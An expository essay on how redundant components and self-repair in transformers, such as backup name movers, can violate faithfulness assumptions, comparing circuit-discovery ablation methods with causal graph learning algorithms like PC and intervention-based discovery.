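# Do redundancy and self-repair in neural networks violate the assumptions behind automated circuit discovery?

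## Circuits, ablations and the two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out, from a network's weights and internal activity, which steps lead from an input to an output. Much of their work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that they hold responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, testing one component after another. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm for this search. The algorithm usually disables or replaces components one at a time, measures the output, and discards every component whose disabling or replacement changes the output little.

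The discarding step assumes that a component plays no part in the behaviour if disabling it did not change the output. This is doubtful because the network may contain a copy of the component, a later component may make up for the loss, or the component may push the output up by one route and down by another. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data have long had a similar problem, and they rule it out with an explicit assumption. They call that assumption faithfulness, but circuit researchers use the same word for something quite different.

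### A transformer as a graph

Almost all research on language model circuits concerns transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes one score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions, followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

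The residual stream connects these parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that holds the running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Each component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. A head in layer 3 can therefore feed a head in layer 9 directly, whatever the layers in between are doing. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading what earlier layers wrote and writing its negative.

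The picture translates into a directed graph without loops, whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to another if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph of heads and MLP layers. Researchers can choose any unit they can intervene on as a node, such as a head, a whole MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature (a direction in the network's activity that stands for some concept).

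In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They acknowledge that this makes a circuit depend on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures recovery.

### Ablation and patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) distilled the usual way of finding a circuit into three steps. First, the researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a score for how well the model does. Second, they decide how finely to divide the network. The third step, which matters most here, is to run a long series of interventions to remove as many components and connections as possible.

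Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. But the mean can be a value the component never produces. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre.

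Patching replaces a component's activation with the activation the same component had on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a value. This requires two prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in some chosen respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John got to the office, John handed the keys to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt prompts of this form by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes Mary and John about equally likely.

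The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" paired with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts locates components that deal with who the politician is. It will not find a component that registers that the answer should be a country, even if that component matters to the output, because its activation is the same on both prompts and swapping it changes nothing.

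Patching also has a direction:

- Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts corrupted activations. It shows which components the model needs in order to keep the behaviour.
- Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations. It shows which components are enough to bring the behaviour back.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose a component C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C is active when at least one of A and B is, which circuit researchers call an OR structure, or redundant paths. Noising A alone then does nothing because B still carries the signal, while denoising finds both. This difference matters a good deal because noising is the current default for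 measuring a component's importance, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

The usual score for these experiments is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the example, this is logit(Mary) − logit(John). A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the score. The logit difference is also roughly linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of different components approximately add up. Probabilities are not linear in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against the right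 answer. However, if a model favours the wrong name, a patch that simply damages the model will lower that name's logit and so look like an improvement.

### The IOI task and its heads

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), which has become the standard test case for circuit discovery. Two names appear, one of them (the subject) appears again, and the model has to predict the other (the indirect object). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a dataset for the task from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

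One can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that works roughly this way, and grouped the heads by role.

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Active at the subject's second mention; attend to its first mention and signal that the name has occurred before |
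| Previous-token and induction heads | Work in pairs to produce the same duplication signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the last position of the prompt, where it steers the name movers away from the subject ("S") |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, lowering the logit of the name they attend to |
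| Backup name movers | Do not normally move the name to the output; take on that job when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

The last two rows, negative and backup name movers, are the awkward ones. Negative name movers lower the model's score on the task, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that they hedge the prediction to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The role of backup name movers cannot be described without mentioning an ablation. More generally, a backup component contributes little in the intact model and more once another component is removed. When later components restore part of the output lost to an ablation in this way, the change is called self-repair.

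### Scoring a circuit, and the other faithfulness

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for evaluating a proposed circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. F(C) is this difference with everything outside C ablated, and M∖K is the model with a set of components K ablated.

**Circuit faithfulness** is how closely the circuit, run alone, matches the full model. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap in task score between model and circuit, |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. Hanna and colleagues rescale it to compare tasks. If the full model scores b on clean prompts and b′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m, then circuit faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), which is 1 for a perfect match. In their version, every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations, and components inside it recompute their outputs from the resulting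 mix of inputs. A component can therefore behave differently in the isolated circuit than in the intact model.

**Completeness** means that the circuit contains every component that matters. For every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, meaning that the circuit responds to the removal of K as the full model does. The number of subsets doubles with each component added, so nobody checks them all. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a test that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether performance collapses.

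**Minimality** requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component v in C, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The definition includes K because removing v alone may show no effect, even when v belongs in the circuit, unless its substitutes are removed first.

Hanna and colleagues regard circuit faithfulness as what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model. Most discovery algorithms optimise some version of it, a numerical score measured by running the circuit.

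Causal faithfulness is an assumption from causal graph learning, where researchers try to infer from data which variables influence which others. Many methods test pairs of variables for independence and leave out the connection between any pair found to be independent. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the condition that makes this safe: every conditional independence in the data must follow from the structure of the graph. In the standard counterexample, one variable raises another directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through an intermediary. The two variables then appear unrelated in the data, even though the graph connects them by two paths. A high circuit faithfulness score does not show whether the network contains this kind of cancellation.

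### Two toy networks

Two very small networks illustrate the problem. Each takes an input x, which is 0 or 1, has two components, A1 and A2, and outputs y = x.

- In the **DUPLICATE** network, A1 = x, A2 = x and y = min(1, A1 + A2).
- In the **COMPENSATING** network, A1 = x, A2 = x − A1 and y = A1 + A2.

The table gives the values for x = 1 under each possible zero ablation. For x = 0, y is 0 in every row.

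| Set to zero | DUPLICATE: A1, A2 | DUPLICATE: y | COMPENSATING: A1, A2 | COMPENSATING: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1 | **1** | 1, 0 | **1** |
| A1 | 0, 1 | **1** | 0, 1 | **1** |
| A2 | 1, 0 | **1** | 1, 0 | **1** |
| A1 and A2 | 0, 0 | **0** | 0, 0 | **0** |

The networks can't be distinguished by y alone, because in both of them ablating A1 or A2 alone leaves the output unchanged and ablating both destroys it. An algorithm that scored components separately would give A1 and A2 zero importance, so it would identify no component in either network as producing the output.

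The reasons differ, though. DUPLICATE is an OR structure, a simplified version of an example that Wang and colleagues use, in which two identical circuits run side by side. Both components are always active and either is enough. In COMPENSATING, A1 produces the whole output of the intact network and A2 outputs zero. A2 computes whatever part of x is missing from A1, so it becomes active only when A1 fails. This makes A2 a backup component and its response a case of perfect self-repair. The network also contains cancelling pathways, since raising A1 by 1 raises y by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through A2. The total effect is zero, and causal faithfulness excludes this sort of coincidence.

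Patching in the other direction, called denoising, distinguishes the two. It takes x = 0 as the corrupted input and inserts clean values from x = 1. In DUPLICATE, setting either A1 or A2 to 1 restores y = 1, so denoising finds both components. In COMPENSATING, setting A1 to 1 makes A2 equal to −1, and y stays at 0. Inserting the clean value of A2 changes nothing, because A2 is 0 on both inputs. Denoising therefore finds neither component unless it patches both together.

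Circuit faithfulness can also miss a component, in this case A2. If the proposed circuit is A1 alone, with A2 held at zero, it outputs 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so its circuit faithfulness is perfect in both networks. Testing completeness reveals the omission. When A1 is ablated as well, the proposed circuit outputs 0 for x = 1, whereas the full network with only A1 ablated still outputs 1.

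These mistakes have different consequences for a safety auditor, someone who examines a model before others rely on it. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help to explain existing safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. Such uses often need a negative claim, either that a component has nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour or that disabling certain components removes it. Suppose that y = 1 is the unwanted behaviour. In COMPENSATING, an auditor who ablates A1, sees no change and clears it has cleared the component that was producing the behaviour. An auditor who accepts A1 as the whole circuit and disables it will find the behaviour still there, now coming from A2. Auditors therefore need to know when a component that shows no effect under ablation may still be involved, and how much they can rely on that result.

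## The causal faithfulness assumption and how cancelling paths break it

A causal graph's nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers usually learn these graphs from observational data because they often can't run the necessary experiments. Epidemiologists, for example, can't randomly assign people to smoke, so they use records of who smoked and who fell ill.

### From a graph to the independencies it predicts

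Most researchers in this field, like circuit researchers, use directed graphs without loops, which they call directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y, and every variable reachable from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. The arrow means that X is a direct cause of Y. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) calls X a direct cause of Y if an experiment that changes X while holding all the other variables fixed can change the probabilities of Y's values.

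The causal Markov condition links the graph to the data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given the values of its parents. In the chain spark → fire → smoke, once we know whether there was a fire, learning whether there was a spark tells us nothing more about smoke. The condition is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables, since a hidden common cause would make two variables vary together for a reason the graph doesn't show.

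A rule called d-separation lists all the independencies that follow from the Markov condition. To apply it, trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether something blocks the path:

- A chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z) is open. Conditioning on Y, which means comparing only cases with the same value of Y, blocks it.
- A collider (X → Y ← Z) is blocked. Conditioning on Y or on a descendant of Y opens it. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, a good battery makes an empty tank more likely.

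Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and the Markov condition then implies that they are independent.

The Markov condition supports inference only from the graph to the data, so it does not justify deleting an edge because two variables are independent in the data. Zhang and Spirtes point out that a graph with an edge between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independencies, because it implies none. Deleting an edge requires the converse assumption, causal faithfulness, which is that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph.

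Even under both assumptions, the data may not determine the direction of every edge. A chain and a fork over the same three variables imply the same independencies, so no independence test can distinguish them. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. A collider whose two causes have no edge between them implies a different pattern, so algorithms can orient some edges from observational data alone.

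### A cancellation worked through

Consider three variables with independent Gaussian noise terms e1, e2 and e3, each with variance 1:

- X1 = e1
- X2 = aX1 + e2
- X3 = bX2 + cX1 + e3

X1 affects X3 directly with strength c, and through X2 with strength ab. Substituting the second equation into the third gives X3 = (c + ab)X1 + be2 + e3, so Cov(X1, X3) = c + ab.

Now let a = −1, b = 1 and c = 1, which are also the strengths of the connections from A1 to A2, from A2 to y and from A1 to y in the COMPENSATING network. The two routes cancel, so X3 = e2 + e3, which doesn't contain X1. X1 and X3 are therefore independent, even though an arrow joins them with a coefficient as large as any other in the model.

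Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first names, in 1991. It is the standard method that relies on independence tests. If it has unlimited data, so that every test gives the right answer, it proceeds as follows.

1. It draws an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. Cov(X1, X2) = −1 and Cov(X2, X3) = 1, so those edges stay. Cov(X1, X3) = 0, so it deletes the edge between X1 and X3 and records that it needed no conditioning to separate them.
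3. It tests the remaining pairs given the third variable. The conditional covariances are −1 for X1 and X2, and 1 for X2 and X3, so both edges stay.
4. It orients the path X1 – X2 – X3. If X2 were the middle of a chain or a fork, separating X1 from X3 would have required conditioning on X2. It did not, so PC makes X2 a collider: X1 → X2 ← X3.

PC has deleted one true edge and reversed another. Its graph implies that changing X2 has no effect on X3, but raising X2 by 1 raises X3 by 1. More data would not help, because none of the tests was wrong. The incorrect graph also fits the data perfectly. It implies that X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent given X2, and both are true (their conditional covariance is 1/2).

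In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues use the same three-variable model and note that the difficulty comes from not knowing the order of the variables. If we knew that X1 came before X2 and X2 before X3, we could regress X3 on X1 and X2 and recover c = 1. Researchers do know the order of a neural network's layers, but if they ablate X1 and let X2 respond, they measure c + ab, which is again zero.

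The philosopher Germund Hesslow described the best-known case of this kind in 1976. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis by acting on the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises that risk too. If the two effects balanced exactly, women on the pill would have thrombosis as often as other women. With X1 as the pill, X2 as pregnancy and X3 as thrombosis, the signs match those above, and PC would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

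### How often paths cancel

The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that paths are very unlikely to cancel exactly by chance. The values of a, b and c that satisfy c + ab = 0 form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so values drawn at random from a smooth distribution satisfy the equation with probability zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines made this argument for linear models in their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, and Meek (1995) proved a matching result for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extended the conclusion to much broader families of models.

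The argument covers only exact cancellation, but with finite data, near-cancellation can also cause errors. If c in the example above is 1.02 instead of 1, the model is faithful, but the correlation between X1 and X3 is only about 0.014. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about 93% of the time, so PC would usually delete the edge. PC would need around 19,000 observations to have an even chance of keeping it, and more if c were closer to 1. Robins and colleagues showed in 2003 that this problem is general, because no single sample size is large enough for all faithful models, even though some sample size is large enough for each.

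As a remedy, Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed a stronger assumption called strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. This rules out near-cancellations and makes it possible to bound the worst-case error. However, the assumption can no longer be defended by arguing that violations have zero volume, because they now include a layer of parameter values around each surface where paths cancel exactly, and that layer has volume.

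Uhler and colleagues derived lower bounds on the share of models with p variables that violate strong faithfulness, assuming that every coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The last column below gives these bounds for 10 variables and λ = 0.01, roughly the sampling error of a correlation estimated from 10,000 observations.

| Shape of the graph, ignoring arrow directions | Share of models in violation is at least | p = 10, λ = 0.01 |
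|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 9% |
| Single ring | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 37% |
| One source and one sink, joined by p − 2 parallel routes | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 99.99% |

Some of these violations don't come from cancellation. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so no paths can cancel, and the 9% consists of models with an edge too weak to detect. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) likewise separates violations caused by trivial coefficients from those caused by cancelling paths. PC also doesn't run every possible test, and counting only the violations that affect it lowers the bound for the ring to about 25% but leaves the bound for parallel routes unchanged. An algorithm may also get the right answer despite an exact violation. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based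 Causal Discovery* (2026) constructs a four-variable example in which its algorithm never performs the only misleading test. Still, the figure for parallel routes is hard to dismiss, and a network with redundant components has parallel routes.

A separate objection is that nobody draws real systems at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers. People still encounter rational numbers constantly, because they don't pick numbers at random. She argues that living things survive by keeping certain quantities constant, which takes mechanisms that offset outside changes.

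Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies widely. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the concentration of ions inside the cell steady. Over the range of conditions in which the slugs live, the salt outside and the ions inside are therefore statistically independent, even though the salt affects the ions by several routes. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so selection pushed the parameters towards a balance that would be a coincidence according to the measure-zero argument. She adds that slow measurement can also make causally related variables look independent. If a system restores its balance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the readings will never show the disturbance.

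Engineered systems such as thermostats, which are meant to stop the weather from affecting a room's temperature, raise the same issue. Weinberger notes that Cartwright and Hoover made a similar point about policymakers who set out to make two effects cancel. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) later argues that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness in a different way from cancelling paths, so the traditional defences don't apply to them and such violations should be widespread. He is less worried than Andersen about the consequences, though, because he thinks models at different time scales can still represent these systems properly.

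*When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophy paper on nonlinear systems, describes how a dependence can disappear without finely balanced coefficients. Suppose predators affect the growth of their prey in opposite directions during the two phases of an ecological cycle. Over a full cycle, the two effects largely average out. This still requires some balance, because the system must spend similar amounts of time in each phase, and the paper says the result is usually a weak dependence rather than exact independence.

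The measure-zero theorem is correct for parameters drawn at random, but training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a loss, so a uniform draw is a poor model of them. Researchers therefore can't rule out cancellation in advance and have to look for it in the trained network. The fact that weights are trained doesn't by itself show that training favours cancellation.

### Copies, switches and combinations

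Causal faithfulness can also fail without cancelling paths, most simply when two components are exact copies. In the DUPLICATE network, x, A1, A2 and y always have the same value. Once we know A2, neither A1 nor y can vary, so A1 and y are independent given A2. By the same reasoning, A2 and y are independent given A1. Either independence would justify deleting an edge into y, even though both components feed y. If we let x vary at random and gave PC all four variables, it would keep at most two edges of any kind, whereas the true graph has four.

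Copies can also be less literal. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) considers a treatment that is an invertible function of a hidden cause. Conditioning on the treatment then also fixes the hidden cause, which hides the confounding that an investigator needs to know about.

Effects can also fail to pass along a single path. Zhang and Spirtes take an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite changes which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator causes the explosion, but the bite doesn't affect whether the bomb explodes. Something similar happens when a backup component takes over from an ablated one.

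Finally, a variable may depend on two causes together but on neither alone. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, use the exclusive-or function (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are fair coin flips, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the output. All three variables look unrelated when tested in pairs, so an algorithm like PC deletes every edge between them.

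### Which violations the data can reveal

Zhang and Spirtes call a violation detectable if no DAG is faithful to the data, because an investigator can then tell that the assumption has failed. A violation is undetectable if the data are faithful to some other, incorrect DAG. The cancellation worked through above is undetectable because X1 → X2 ← X3 fits the data perfectly. Exact copies are detectable because every pair is dependent, but conditioning on any third variable makes the pair independent, and no DAG predicts this combination. But detecting the failure doesn't tell us which copy is causally responsible.

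Small changes to the pill example move it from one category to the other. Suppose the clotting chemical that the pill produces is added as a fourth variable, so that the pill affects thrombosis only through the chemical and through pregnancy. PC now correctly omits the edge between the pill and thrombosis. But because the two are independent without any conditioning, it still makes pregnancy a collider and reverses an arrow. This time the data contain evidence of the error, because the pill and thrombosis are also independent given the chemical and pregnancy together, which could not happen if pregnancy were a collider between them.

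Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, built an algorithm on this kind of clue. They distinguish two parts of causal faithfulness. Adjacency faithfulness requires two variables joined by an edge to be dependent whatever other variables one conditions on. Orientation faithfulness requires three variables in a row, whose ends are not joined, to show the dependence pattern that matches the middle variable's role as a collider or non-collider. If adjacency faithfulness holds, the data can reveal any failure of orientation faithfulness. Their Conservative PC algorithm therefore looks for more sets of variables that make the two ends independent, and leaves the arrows undecided if only some of those sets contain the middle variable. In simulations it was nearly as fast as PC and more accurate at moderate sample sizes, even when the true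 model was faithful. Zhang and Spirtes attribute the gain in accuracy to near-violations of faithfulness, which the extra check also catches.

Some violations of adjacency faithfulness are detectable. Suppose the pill affects thrombosis both directly and through pregnancy and then blood flow, and the two routes cancel. The pill and thrombosis then share an edge but look independent. No DAG over the four variables fits the data, so the violation is detectable. The three-variable version is undetectable because its variables form a triangle, with an edge between every pair. Zhang and Spirtes proved that every undetectable violation involves a failure of triangle faithfulness, which means that some sort of cancellation has occurred within a triangle.

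This is reassuring for sparse graphs, which have few triangles, but in a transformer any three components in different layers form a triangle, because every component can read what all earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The theorem also requires that removing one or more true edges always violates the Markov condition. Exact copies break this requirement. In DUPLICATE, the graph without the edge from A1 to y still satisfies the condition.

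Researchers have proposed several assumptions that demand less than full causal faithfulness:

| Assumption | What it requires | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency faithfulness | Variables joined by an edge are dependent, whatever one conditions on | Cancellation between variables with no edge between them |
| Triangle faithfulness | The same, but only within triangles and only while the path through the third variable is open | Cancellation around longer loops; XOR |
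| 2-adjacency faithfulness (Marx and colleagues) | A variable shows a dependence on each neighbour, either alone or together with one other variable | XOR; some cancelling paths |

The weaker assumptions also support only weaker conclusions. Marx and colleagues can detect that three variables form an XOR, but without further information they can't tell which of the three is the output. Considering variables in pairs isn't always enough, either. In *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, Ramazi and Kalantari (2026) study variables whose dependence appears only when a larger set of other variables is considered together, and show that PC and its more cautious variants can miss them.

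None of the assumptions in the table deals with near-cancellation, so researchers have added margins to handle it. One version requires the correlation between two variables to be at least some fraction k of the direct effect between them, which rules out a strong effect with a negligible correlation. A related condition, k-triangle faithfulness, applies a margin within triangles. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, adopts it for linear models and asks how much wider a confidence interval for a causal effect must be when the graph is uncertain.

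Whether a near-violation of faithfulness is harmful depends on which edge is weak. Suppose we want to estimate the effect of X on Y. A third variable, Z, may be either a common cause of X and Y or a step between them, and a fourth, W, affects X. A weak edge between X and Z does little harm, because the two possible graphs then imply almost the same effect. If the edge from W to X is weak, the data can barely distinguish the graphs, yet the effects they imply differ by a fixed amount, so an interval that covers both can't shrink below that amount, however much data one collects. Some of Zhao's favourable results, however, depend on k-triangle faithfulness itself to exclude the rival graphs, because the data do not.

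Soares and colleagues propose to learn the margin. Their naturalness assumption is that the strength of an observed association limits how strong the underlying causal effect can be. They estimate this limit from earlier randomised trials on similar problems, where both the association and the true effect are available, so the method only works if such trials have already been run.

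## Which assumption circuit discovery needs when it can intervene

Epidemiologists need causal faithfulness because they don't know the graph and often can't run experiments. Neural network researchers, by contrast, have the weights, so they know which components can affect which others, and no hidden common cause acts from outside. They can also set any component to any value, rerun the same input and see exactly what changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, and that we can measure and manipulate its variables with perfect precision, unlike those of the weather or an economy. One could argue that comparing circuit discovery with causal graph learning is therefore a mistake, since anyone who can read the weights can see an edge that the PC algorithm would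 delete.

This is a good reason to think that circuit researchers don't need causal faithfulness in its observational form. But knowing the edges doesn't tell them which components produced a particular output. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of the other variables. An ablation tests only the setting the network reaches on the chosen prompt. In the DUPLICATE network, A1 is a parent of y because y follows A1 whenever A2 is 0. But when x is 1, A2 is also 1, so ablating A1 doesn't change y.

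Anyone who discards components because single ablations had no effect assumes that if a component is involved in the behaviour, altering it alone changes the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, accepts that this assumption can fail, since a behaviour may have more than one sufficient cause, but is still optimistic because researchers can run a model on the same input repeatedly and test a different component each time. Whether this is enough depends on which tests they run. Causal graph researchers have developed two versions of the assumption, mainly for gene experiments.

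### Intervention faithfulness

Biologists can switch off genes one at a time and record how the activity of the other genes changes. In *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024) asked what one can learn about a causal graph from such experiments. For each pair of variables i and j, they compare the distribution of j without any intervention to its distribution when an experimenter sets i. They call a system ε-interventionally faithful if the distance between the two exceeds ε exactly when a directed path runs from i to j.

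A change in i can't reach j without a path from i to j. Circuit discovery needs the further assumption that whenever such a path exists, intervening on i noticeably changes j.

Chevalley and colleagues prove that, given this assumption and an intervention on every variable, the ordering with the best score on their measure always puts causes before effects. Their algorithm, Intersort, searches for this ordering. On simulated systems of 30 variables, with 5,000 observational samples and 100 samples per intervention, it beat PC and three other methods in almost every setting. Circuit researchers don't need the ordering, since a transformer's layers already supply it, but they do need to know whether the assumption is plausible.

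The main theoretical argument for this assumption is that in a linear model with coefficients drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the total effect along directed paths is nonzero with probability one. This is the same as the measure-zero defence of causal faithfulness, and it has the same weakness, because training doesn't draw weights at random. Intersort's results don't settle whether the assumption holds in trained networks either, since the simulations used randomly generated systems.

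Cancelling paths violate the new assumption as well as the old one. In the three-variable model whose two routes cancel, forcing X1 to a higher value doesn't change X3. Chevalley and colleagues derive weaker error bounds for systems in which an intervention visibly affects only the children of its target. These bounds allow for cancellation between variables not joined by an edge, but they don't cover the three-variable model, where X3 is a child of X1 and still doesn't respond.

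### A weaker condition that allows cancellation

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, avoid this problem by relying only on effects that have a single route to travel. They call their condition intervention-immediacy faithfulness. It uses three definitions:

- The **change set** of an intervention contains every variable whose distribution the intervention changes.
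- A **most immediate child** of A is a child that A can reach only by the edge between them. Every variable with children has at least one. To find it, take whichever child comes earliest in the causal order, since no other child can lie on a route to it.
- The **conditional change set** contains every variable that changes when the experimenter intervenes on A while already holding some other variables, B, under intervention.

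Holding B fixed blocks every path through B. A child that A could reach by several paths may then become a most immediate child of A. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness requires every most immediate child to respond to an intervention on its parent, whichever other variables the experimenter already holds fixed.

The interventions must be hard, meaning they cut a variable off from its parents and set it to a new value. Ablation and patching both do this. Mazaheri and colleagues also assume a single fixed intervention for each variable, such as one particular way of knocking out a gene.

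In a linear model, the condition depends only on individual edges, not on the strengths of competing routes. If we require a response of at least λ per unit of change, it holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value. Violations are therefore much rarer than violations of strong faithfulness. For example, a graph of ten variables in which eight parallel routes join one source to one sink has 16 edges. With λ = 0.01 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 15% of models on this graph violate the condition. For strong faithfulness, the bound that Uhler and colleagues derived for the same graph was over 99.99%. The comparison is rough because one threshold applies to coefficients and the other to correlations.

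The algorithm that uses this condition has a budget, k, which is the largest number of variables the experimenter can intervene on at once.

1. Intervene on each variable alone, and draw an edge from it to everything else in its change set.
2. Wherever the arrows lead from i to j through other variables, add a direct edge from i to j as well. This gives the transitive closure, in which every variable has an edge to everything downstream of it.
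3. Take the variables in causal order. For each edge from i to j, find the smallest set Z that blocks every other route between them. If Z has fewer than k members, hold Z fixed and intervene on i too. Delete the edge if j doesn't respond.

In the three-variable model, step 1 finds the edges X1 → X2 and X2 → X3 but misses X1 → X3, because X1's effects on X3 along the two routes cancel. Step 2 adds the missing edge as a candidate. Step 3 holds X2 fixed and raises X1 by 1. X3 rises by 1, so the edge stays. If there were no direct edge, X3 would not change and the algorithm would delete the candidate. With k = 2, the algorithm therefore recovers the correct graph, which PC gets wrong no matter how much data it has.

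Two variables with no edge between them may still be connected by several routes that share no intermediate variable. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the exact graph if k exceeds the largest number of these routes between any such pair. The number of interventions grows only with the square of the number of variables.

If k is too small, the algorithm returns the k-robust transitive closure, which is the true graph plus an edge between every two variables that stay connected whenever fewer than k others are removed. With k = 1, for example, the chain A → B → C looks the same as a graph that also has an edge from A to C. Intervening on A changes both B and C in either graph, and only a joint intervention or an independence test can tell the two graphs apart.

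### What the simulations add

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 edges each. Effects were linear and the noise had variance 1. Each intervention reset a variable to an average of δ, so δ = 5 means a shift of five noise standard deviations. They drew 1,000 samples without intervention and 1,000 for each intervention. They compared the algorithm with PC, using interventions only to orient PC's edges, and with IGSP, which combines interventional data with independence tests. They scored each method by the number of edges it got wrong.

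With coefficients between −1 and 1 and δ = 1, all the methods did about equally well. At δ = 5 and above, the new algorithm did better than both other methods when k was at least 2. With no limit on k and δ = 10, it got about 4 edges wrong.

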